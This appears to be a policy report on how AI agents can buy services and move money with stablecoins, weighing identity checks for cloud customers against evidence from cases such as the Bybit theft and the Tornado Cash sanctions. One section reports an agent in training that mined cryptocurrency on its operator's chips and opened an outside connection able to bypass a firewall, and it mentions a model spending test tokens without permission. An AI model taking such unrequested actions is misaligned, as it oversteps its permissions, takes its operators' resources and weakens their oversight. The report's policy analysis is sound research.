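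| Purchase | What the seller usually learns about the payer | Who may check identity |
|---|---|---|
| Data, software and AI models through x402 | A wallet address | Usually nobody |
| Cloud servers | An email address and a payment method | The card issuer, if the customer pays by card |
| Human work | Whatever the hiring platform or the agent discloses | The worker's exchange, which identifies the worker |
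| Goods bought with a crypto-funded card | Ordinary card details | The card issuer, which identifies the cardholder |
| Goods from a shop that accepts stablecoins | Contact details and often a delivery address | The payment company, which identifies the shop |

Paid web services are the easiest thing for software to buy. According to PYMNTS, Amazon's payment service for agents lets them buy data feeds, paywalled articles and other digital services with USDC, often for a fraction of a cent. Warner Bros. Discovery has been testing it for premium content. Amazon planned to add hotel bookings and payments to merchants later in 2026, which would let agents buy things well beyond what they need to run. PYMNTS also reports that most agents still need a human to approve each transaction. The amounts are small so far. Even the higher estimate of agents' x402 spending for August is below $60,000.

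Cloud companies usually know more about their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed US rule on cloud customers, reports, based on what companies and others told the government, that providers had no uniform set of questions for new customers but normally required an email address and a payment method. Investigators can trace a card to an identified holder, but a provider that accepts stablecoins from an unhosted wallet has no such link unless it asks for identification itself.

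The largest cloud companies mainly take payment by card or bank account, but some smaller hosting companies and blockchain-based computing markets accept tokens. At $2 an hour per AI chip, the data seller's $10,000 would rent a machine with eight chips for about 26 days. That could be enough to run a capable open-weight model, but it is far too little to train a leading one.

Agents can also hire people through platforms such as RentaHuman, which Qu and colleagues describe. A worker paid in stablecoins will often want local currency and may have to pass an exchange's identity check to get it. That check identifies the worker, not the agent's principal. Tax rules generally require a business to collect details from its contractors, but contractors have no matching duty to investigate who is paying them. A person could therefore deliver a parcel for an agent without knowing who, if anyone,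 had directed the agent.

Crypto-funded cards work in the most places, because the shop receives an ordinary card payment. The card issuer normally has to identify the cardholder, even if the money comes from an unhosted wallet, so these cards are convenient for an agent with an identified principal but of little use to other agents. Gift cards are easier to get without identification, though they usually hold small sums and work at a single retailer.

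Some ordinary online shops accept stablecoins through a payment company. Shopify, which supplies software to online shops, began offering USDC payments in June 2025, and shops receive their local currency by default. The payment company must identify the shop, but the shop may know its customer only by an email address. Physical goods also need a delivery address, which can give investigators a lead that a purchase of data does not.

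### FATF's evidence on direct purchases

In its March 2026 report, FATF found that some people and organisations had bought prohibited goods with stablecoins without cashing out through an intermediary. Its most serious examples involve governments under sanctions. It cites an international sanctions monitoring team's report that North Korea's main arms-trading organisation has tried since at least 2023 to pay for banned goods and services with stablecoins. North Korean organisations have used USDT in deals for military equipment and for raw materials such as copper for munitions. Sanctioned Iranian buyers have used crypto to obtain drone components, often preferring stablecoins.

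Like an agent that has no bank account, these buyers want particular goods and find using a bank difficult or dangerous. FATF notes that a USDT payment is faster and easier to arrange than carrying cash across a border. But none of these cases involves an AI agent. A state's arms buyers have human contacts and suppliers willing to break the law, whereas an agent that wants a server needs only a lawful business that accepts tokens.

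Drug traffickers also pay overseas chemical suppliers in stablecoins. FATF says those stablecoins are then quickly converted into local currency or reinvested in drug production. A buyer who spends stablecoins directly may therefore avoid using an off-ramp, but the seller may still use one.

FATF acknowledges that there is little data on how widely people use stablecoins to buy goods and services. When it previously tried to measure direct transfers between users, the figures from different data providers varied so much that it could not give definitive ones. Blockchain records cannot supply the missing data because they do not show what a payment was for.

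FATF wants governments and companies to monitor whether people increasingly buy things with stablecoins without using on-ramps and off-ramps, and whether better data on direct transfers become available. Monitoring is a sensible response to weak evidence, but it does not require any seller to identify its customers.

### Moving the identity check to the purchase

Governments could ask sellers to identify buyers before supplying them. The United States has a similar rule for cash, which requires businesses to report customers who pay them more than $10,000. Congress extended this rule to digital assets in 2021, but in January 2024 the Internal Revenue Service told businesses not to count digital assets until it had issued regulations. Those regulations do not appear to be in force. Even if they were, the data seller could spend its $10,000 without being reported, because the rule covers only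 larger payments.

Cloud computing is a more promising place to check identities because nearly every agent needs a computer to run on, and many rent one. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that US cloud companies verify customers who buy very large amounts of computing power. A provider already bills each customer for the hours they use its chips, so it could convert those hours into total calculations and watch for customers who reached 50% and then 80% of a threshold. A customer who crossed the threshold without passing the identity check would lose access.

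For a company, the check could cover its registration, directors and beneficial owners, and the general purpose of the work. Egan and Heim briefly consider an AI agent as the customer, imagining a worm-like model that seeks more computing power, perhaps to copy itself. They say providers should make sure their customers are legitimate legal entities. An agent with no identified principal would fail this test for the same reason it fails a bank's.

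But the proposed threshold would exempt almost every agent. Egan and Heim suggest starting at roughly the computing power used to train leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, which they estimate cost $50 million to train, 5,000 times the data seller's $10,000. They also focus on training and mostly leave running finished models to later work. Their paper mentions a tiered system, with a light check for all cloud customers and a thorough one for the largest. Only the light check would affect an agent like the data seller.

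The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule of January 2024 came closer to a general check. It would have required US cloud providers to collect every new customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, IP addresses, and means and source of payment. Providers would have had to verify the identities of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners of accounts, keep the records for two years after an account was closed or last used, and ensure that foreign resellers of their services did the same. Providers with an approved programme against abuse could have applied for an exemption.

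The identity check had no minimum purchase size, so it could have applied to a $300 server, but providers would not have had to verify American customers. If the data seller's account were in the name of an American owner who had died, the provider could have kept that name on file without checking it.

The comment period closed in April 2024, and no final version of the rule appears to have followed. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, lists the rule as not enacted, based on a March 2025 copy of the text. The rule was based on two presidential orders. President Trump revoked the later one, the basis for the parts on AI training and foreign resellers, in January 2025. The basic identity check came from a 2021 order that the revocation did not affect, so the Commerce Department could still revive it.

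### Objections to identity checks for cloud customers

*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that the rule would mostly burden honest customers, because criminals would use stolen payment details, shell companies or verified accounts bought from other people. Banks' identity checks have the same weakness, but they still make crime more expensive and give investigators records to follow. The objection is strongest for a capable human principal who is hiding, and weaker for an agent whose owner has disappeared.

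ITIF also points out that a provider cannot tell a foreign customer from an American one without checking both, because a foreign customer could claim to be American. Verifying everyone would fix this serious flaw in the proposed rule, but it would also cost more and put many more identity documents at risk of theft. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, raised "grave concerns" about the harm to companies and to users who value privacy and security. Its members would have had to pay for the checks, but the privacy concern does not depend on their motives.

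ITIF also objects that banks can see the transactions they report as suspicious, while cloud companies generally cannot see what customers do on the machines they rent. This is a good argument against making cloud companies file suspicious activity reports as banks do. It matters less for an identity check, which only has to establish who rented the machine.

Customers could also move to providers in other countries. Egan and Heim acknowledge this risk and recommend international cooperation, perhaps through a body like FATF. Agents make the problem harder because software can often move to another provider more easily than a company can.

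### Checks on remote access to AI chips

Since 2024, US policy has focused on access to advanced chips by companies from China and other restricted countries. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) allows some chip exports to China if the receiving company meets conditions that include "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access.

A broader rule took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know a data centre will use their chips to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China,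 Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of the chips' combined speed. About 750 Nvidia H100 chips would reach that threshold. The eight-chip machine in the earlier example would be about 1% of it if it used H100s. The rule gives data centres a strong reason to find out where their largest customers are based, but it is not a general identity check for people or agents who rent a few machines.

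### Agents that obtained or spent crypto

In the known cases of agents handling crypto with little direction, a human usually controlled the keys or the agent used somebody else's. Truth Terminal, an agent that promoted a joke cryptocurrency, became nominally rich, but its developer, Andy Ayrey, controlled the wallet, according to press accounts. The case shows that an agent can attract money, but not that it can keep or spend it against its developer's wishes. The OpenAI model that spent test tokens without permission used someone else's wallet. Spore.fun's agents hold their own wallets, but much of their money comes from people speculating on their tokens.

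A case at the Chinese technology company Alibaba involved less human direction. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, a model for agents that write software and do other tasks. During training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker. When the violations recurred across several training runs, the researchers compared the times of the alerts with records of the agent's activity and found that the suspicious traffic matched episodes in which the agent had been using tools and running code.

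The agent had used some of the training chips to mine cryptocurrency, doing calculations for a blockchain in return for coins. It had also opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone bypass the firewall. The researchers had not asked for either action, and neither was necessary for the agent's tasks. They describe the behaviour as a side effect of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. They later created training examples in which agents complete similar tasks safely.

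*Let It Flow* does not name the wallet that would have received the coins, say who controlled its key or report any earnings. It is therefore unclear whether the agent had its own wallet, and there is no evidence that it bought anything. An agent can earn money from mining without having customers, but mining uses electricity and expensive chips. Alibaba was paying for both here, so even a small amount of crypto could have been a gain for whoever held the key.

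The case shows that an agent can start trying to obtain crypto without being told to. The firewall detected the problem because it monitored the servers' activity. An identity check on the cloud customer would have found only Alibaba, which was entitled to use the servers.

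## What anti-money-laundering work on crypto has achieved

Police, regulators and companies have spent years trying to stop thieves, scammers and sanctioned governments from using crypto. Like a hidden principal, these users hold tokens and do not want a bank to know who they are. No government has yet had to stop large sums from leaving an agent economy, so this history is the best available evidence of what controls at exit points can do.

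### How much illicit money moves through crypto

Chainalysis estimates that illicit addresses received at least $154 billion in 2025. FATF, citing this estimate, reports that stablecoins made up 84% of the total, compared with 30% of all blockchain transaction volume.

A company produces such an estimate by linking addresses to known thieves, scammers, sanctioned organisations and other illicit users, then adding up what those addresses received. TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) reaches a similar total of $158 billion, or 1.2% of the crypto volume TRM could attribute, down from 1.3% in 2024. The percentage depends heavily on what counts as volume, because trading programs send the same money back and forth many times, which makes crime's share look smaller. The illicit share was 2.7% when measured against the money that left exchanges and similar businesses.

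Estimates of illicit crypto flows usually grow as investigators identify more addresses. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised the company's estimate for 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion. Its first estimate for 2024, $40.9 billion, had risen to $57.2 billion by the time Torpey wrote *Illicit Crypto Flows Climbed to $154 Billion in 2025*. The 2025 figure will probably rise too.

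The totals also depend on whom governments have sanctioned. Asia Times reports that sanctioned entities received $104 billion of the $154 billion, up 694% in a year. By these figures, all other illicit activity grew only from about $44 billion to $50 billion. Much of the sanctioned money moved through A7A5, a stablecoin tied to the Russian rouble that launched in February 2025. TRM counts $72 billion of A7A5 transactions in its total but acknowledges that not all were sanctions evasion. The 84% figure is therefore weaker evidence about dollar stablecoins like USDC than it first appears.

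Chainalysis and TRM report similar totals, but their underlying figures differ widely. Fortune (2026) gives Chainalysis's figure for A7A5 as roughly $93 billion, about $21 billion more than TRM's. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports that Chainalysis traced $16.1 billion to Chinese-language laundering networks. TRM's figure is over $103 billion, but it covers a broader category that includes escrow services.

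TRM leaves out crimes committed in ordinary money whose proceeds are later converted to crypto, as well as addresses that nobody has linked to a crime. Both companies sell tracing tools, so they benefit if crypto crime looks like a large problem. Transparency International U.S. (2026) reasonably concludes that the scale is significant even though no single estimate is precise.

Individual cases are more informative than these totals, which cannot show whether controls are working. Better tracing and new sanctions both raise the estimated total, even if criminals move no more money than before.

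### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole nearly $1.46 billion, mostly in ether, from Bybit, a crypto exchange based in Dubai. FATF says they moved the money through mixers (services that hide the link between sender and recipient), bridges between blockchains, and more than 125,000 Ethereum wallets. An equal split would have put less than $12,000 in each wallet, not much more than the data seller's $10,000.

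The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes the thousands of transactions as an attempt to overwhelm the people tracing the money. It says there were only three main opportunities to freeze the funds, all of them brief. Ether has no issuer that could freeze it, so investigators had to wait until the money reached a business or was exchanged for a token that somebody controlled.

Two months after the theft, according to ForkLog, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that 68.6% of the money was still traceable, 27.6% had "gone dark" and 3.8% was frozen. In the latest figures, from a press release of 8 August 2026, Bybit (2026) says that it has recovered about $48.4 million and that more than 28 exchanges and custodians have frozen another $30.5 million. Together, these sums are about 5.4% of the stolen money, a year and a half after the theft. Bybit would like its recovery effort to look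 successful, so it is unlikely to have understated them.

Investigators could therefore follow most of the money for at least two months but stop only a little of it. In August 2026, Bybit announced that a US court had ordered the unidentified holders of certain stolen assets not to move them. Such an order can help persuade an exchange to keep an account frozen, but it has much less effect on someone in North Korea who controls a private key.

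The case also led authorities to act against services the hackers used. German authorities shut down the exchange eXch, and German and Swiss authorities later disrupted the mixer Cryptomixer. Bybit says both had been important channels for illicit money.

North Korea is an extreme test of these controls because its hackers have had years of practice and work for a government that protects them. An ordinary person hiding behind an agent would probably be easier to catch, although police would make less effort to recover $10,000.

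### The Tornado Cash sanctions

Tornado Cash is a mixer that runs as a set of programs on Ethereum and other blockchains. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as one ether, and keeps a secret code. Later, the user proves that one of the deposits is theirs, without revealing which, and withdraws the same amount to a new address. If 1,000 deposits are waiting, an observer knows only that the withdrawal matches one of them. Paid intermediaries called relayers often submit the withdrawals, because a new address has no ether to pay the network fee.

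On 8 August 2022, OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash, saying that criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019. OFAC seems to have counted nearly all deposits, including lawful ones, because the quarterly data in Bitquery's *Tornado Cash is coming back?* add up to about $7.4 billion of ether deposits by the end of June 2022. *Crypto privacy after sanctions* (Wu and Bear, 2026) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study that put the non-illicit share of the volume at about 70%. The illicit share still included more than $455 million stolen by the North Korean hacking group Lazarus, according to *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*, a Reuters story on Fidelity's site.

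Six users, funded by Coinbase, sued the Treasury over its sanctions on Tornado Cash. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, a US appeals court ruled on 26 November 2024 that smart contracts nobody can change are not the "property" of a foreign person or organisation, so OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, had exceeded its powers. The sanctions stayed in place until 21 March 2025, when the government removed Tornado Cash from its list, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Notice* (2025) to the trial court. People involved in the project still faced prosecution. In August 2025, a jury convicted one of its founders of running an unlicensed money transmission business but could not agree on a money laundering charge.

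Every study of the sanctions found a steep fall in use. *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a New York Fed staff report (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), found that transaction volume on Ethereum fell by about 72%. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) found declines of more than 90% within a month on each of three blockchains. Wu and Bear found that average daily transactions fell by 97% for the main version of the mixer. The percentages differ because the studies cover different periods and measure different things.

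The Tornado Cash programs ran as before. Bitquery found that three of the largest relayers stopped within days of the announcement and that seven of the ten largest never returned. The companies that assemble Ethereum's blocks reacted more slowly. Brownworth and colleagues found no overall sign that these companies were excluding Tornado Cash transactions at first, but some large ones began to do so after a court sided with the Treasury in August 2023. Two companies then produced over half of the blocks that still included such transactions. A network without an owner can therefore depend on a few businesses that governments can pressure.

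After the sanctions on Tornado Cash, lawful users were more likely than criminals to leave the mixer. Wu and Bear found that the share of depositors whose money came from a centralised exchange, which usually checks its customers' identities, fell from 14% to under 3%. They also cite a study that found attackers used Tornado Cash in 78% of Ethereum-related security incidents between the sanctions and the middle of 2025. Brownworth and colleagues found that the amount held in all but the largest of the mixer's pools recovered to above its earlier level, so the service could still hide its remaining users.

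Studies differ on how much the mixer recovered after the government lifted the sanctions. Cristodaro and colleagues saw little recovery by June 2025. Bitquery, whose data run to August 2026, found that deposits rose by 69% in April 2025 and now exceed their old yearly peak by 6.2%. Both can be right, since a 69% rise from a very low level is hard to see on a chart that includes 2022. The new record also overstates the recovery, because nearly two thirds of deposits in July 2026 were of the smallest size, 0.1 ether. About a third fewer people use the mixer than before the sanctions, and the hundred largest depositors supply 42% of the money, up from 24%.

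Some of the lost business went elsewhere. TRM Labs' *The TOP Takeover* estimates that Tornado Cash's share of all crypto mixing fell from 59% to about 16% after the sanctions, then recovered to more than 40% by late 2025. *Topological Analysis of Mixer Activities in the Bitcoin Network* (2025) notes that users of sanctioned or closed mixers moved to new ones, while Lazarus created its own. But Wu and Bear found that average combined use of Ethereum privacy services fell by 48%. Many people evidently stopped mixing on Ethereum instead of switching to a competitor. Wu and Bear also report that the most capable criminals had largely moved to bridges and decentralised exchanges by 2025.

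### What issuers' freezes have achieved

Freezes have stopped far more money than Bybit recovered. AMLBot, which sells wallet-screening software, counted roughly $3.3 billion of USDT that Tether froze between 2023 and 2025, and about $109 million of USDC that Circle froze. Tether froze more partly because it often acts on requests from police, while Circle generally waits for a legal order. Together, these freezes equal a little over 1% of Chainalysis's latest estimates of illicit volume for those three years. This comparison is rough, because the same dollar can count towards illicit volume several times but an issuer normally freezes it only once.

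A freeze can also come too late. In 2025, AMLBot estimated that holders had moved about $78 million out of USDT wallets after Tether began freezing them but before the freeze took effect. That is small compared with the $3.3 billion. The longer delay probably comes earlier, while investigators connect an address to a crime and ask the issuer to act.

Criminals have responded to freezes by seeking tokens that nobody can freeze. In its July update, FATF (2026) describes a Cambodian financial conglomerate that laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025. After a stablecoin issuer froze over $29 million in a wallet linked to the group, the group launched its own dollar stablecoin and advertised it as immune to freezing. The frozen funds were less than 1% of the $4 billion, but FATF considers the freeze a direct cause of the new token. The launch does not show that the group's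 customers moved their money into the token, because launching a token is much easier than persuading people to accept it.

FATF expects something similar in Iran. In mid-2025, issuers froze USDT at addresses linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. FATF says this "may encourage" sanctioned Iranians to move to Dai, which has no freeze function, but this is a prediction rather than a measured flow. Iranian buyers would also have to find suppliers who accept Dai or exchange it before paying.

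Russia's A7A5 is better evidence that large users will leave dollar stablecoins, because Chainalysis and TRM both measured tens of billions of dollars in transactions. TRM describes the token as part of a strategy to depend less on dollar-backed payment systems. But A7A5 has the support of a large state and its trading partners, and an agent's owner could not create a comparable market.

### Where controls work and where the money goes

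Controls have had the most effect at businesses that governments supervise. TRM found that flows between sanctioned entities and centralised exchanges fell by nearly 30% from 2024 to 2025, while flows between these entities and services that are decentralised or check no identities rose by more than 200%. TRM attributes the change partly to better screening at exchanges and a greater risk of freezes. The percentages do not prove that the same money moved from exchanges to the other services, since flows to and from those services may have started from a much smaller amount.

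In FATF's cases, many launderers instead use unlicensed brokers who exchange stablecoins for ordinary money, often in countries with weak supervision. Some offshore exchanges pose as ordinary customers to open accounts at licensed exchanges, so the money passes through a regulated business that has identified the wrong party.

Public ledgers help investigators find patterns, but investigators need other evidence to identify the people behind them. On 5 November 2025, Bitquery saw sixteen new wallets begin depositing money in Tornado Cash within three hours. Each had received its money from a single other wallet, and three deposited exactly 5,200 ether. One person or group almost certainly controlled them all. Bitquery did not identify anyone. To do so, it would have had to trace each chain of wallets back to an address with a known owner. This is why exchanges' identity records are valuable,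 even if a launderer used the exchange long before the crime.

The controls have had some successes, although overall recovery is weak. In October 2025, US prosecutors asked a court to let the government keep about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth around $15 billion, that they linked to the head of a Cambodian scam network. The coins had been in unhosted wallets but were already in government custody. The case involved about ten times as much money as the Bybit theft. In June 2025, according to FATF, Spanish police and their partners broke up an investment fraud network that had allegedly laundered €460 million.

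Controls also make laundering more expensive. *The Dark Art of Financial Disguise in Web3* (2025) reports that mixers typically charge 0.5% to 4%. On the data seller's $10,000, that would be $50 to $400, before the owner converted any of it into bank money. Wu and Bear conclude that the Tornado Cash sanctions imposed real operating costs on criminals, who had to change services, then change again when authorities sanctioned or seized the replacements.

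### What it costs to get $10,000 out

A simple formula shows how these costs affect a holder's choice:

cost of a route = fees + value of delay + (chance of loss × amount)

The value of delay is what the holder would pay to get the money sooner. Loss includes theft, fraud by a buyer, and a freeze that the holder cannot or will not challenge.

Suppose the data seller's owner is hiding and wants to turn the $10,000 into bank money. All the numbers in this table are invented:

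| Route | Fees | Value of delay | Chance of loss | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange with strict identity checks | $50 | $50 | 40% | $4,000 | $4,100 |
| Service with weak checks | $300 | $100 | 6% | $600 | $1,000 |
| Private sale | $500 | $200 | 8% | $800 | $1,500 |

For a hidden owner, the strict exchange has the lowest fees but the highest total cost, because it may hold the money until the owner shows identification. This makes the exchange almost useless to the hidden owner, who will choose the service with weak checks. The identity check hardly affects a company with nothing to hide, whose chance of loss at the strict exchange might be 0.2%, which would reduce the total cost there to $120.

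If regulators make the strict exchange even stricter, the hidden owner's cost stays at $1,000, because the owner was not going to use that exchange anyway. If they instead raise the chance of loss at the weak service from 6% to 30%, using that service would cost $3,400. The owner would then switch to a private sale at $1,500, so making the weak service $2,400 more expensive would raise the owner's cost by only $500.

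The holder's actual cost is the lowest one available:

C = min(C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ)

Here C₁ to Cₙ are the costs of the available routes. Tightening the cheapest route raises C only up to the cost of the next cheapest. If the authorities also raised the chance of loss in private sales to 35%, that route would cost $4,200, and the owner's cheapest route would be the weak service at $3,400. Spreading effort across several routes can therefore achieve much more than putting the same effort into one, which supports FATF's concern about countries with weak rules. If the owner only wants server time, a host that accepts stablecoins may be cheaper than all three.

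The formula leaves out the risk of prison, which would raise the cost for most people. It also assumes each route can handle any amount. A private buyer might have $10,000 but not $1.46 billion, so someone stealing that much has to use many buyers or services and run more risks. Existing controls probably constrain large sums better than the smaller amounts agents usually hold.

### What carries over to agents

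Software can spread a balance across thousands of new addresses for small fees. The Bybit hackers could already do this in 2025, so agents would mainly let less skilled people do the same. FATF warns that criminals could avoid the safeguards of commercial AI models by running open-weight models on their own machines, and could use them to automate moving stolen money.

Splitting a payment is less useful than it may seem. If an owner divides an amount A into n equal payments, each with the same chance of loss p, the expected loss is:

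n × p × (A / n) = p × A

This is the same as for a single payment. Splitting helps only if smaller payments have a lower chance of loss, for example because they fall below a reporting threshold. Small payments can also attract attention. FATF describes an exchange operating in France that became suspicious of a customer who frequently sent small amounts of stablecoins to one outside wallet. Blockchain analysis linked that wallet to terrorist financing, and the exchange reported the customer to the authorities.

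Unfortunately, frequent small payments are also how honest agents do business, so exchanges face the same dilemma as banks that monitor agents' accounts.

Most agents depend on companies that a government can compel to act. A typical agent needs a model provider, a server company, a wallet provider and perhaps an x402 facilitator. These companies have something to lose, as did Tornado Cash's relayers, who largely stopped when the legal risk increased. An order to Coinbase, the largest facilitator, could affect much of the x402 market within a day. It would have less effect on an agent that runs an open-weight model on its owner's computer, holds its own key and pays sellers directly.

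The threat of punishment may deter AI agents less than it deters people. The Tornado Cash sanctions worked mainly because people feared breaking the law. An agent with no principal has no career or freedom to lose, although the people who run its servers do. Such an agent might also accept longer delays or larger losses than a human thief would, provided it could still pay for its computing.

Stricter controls could also change who uses agent payments, as they did at Tornado Cash. If sanctions or heavy liability drove large facilitators out of the market, companies with bank accounts could return to cards and invoices. Agent owners with the strongest reasons to hide would be more likely to stay, and they would have fewer honest agents' payments to hide among.
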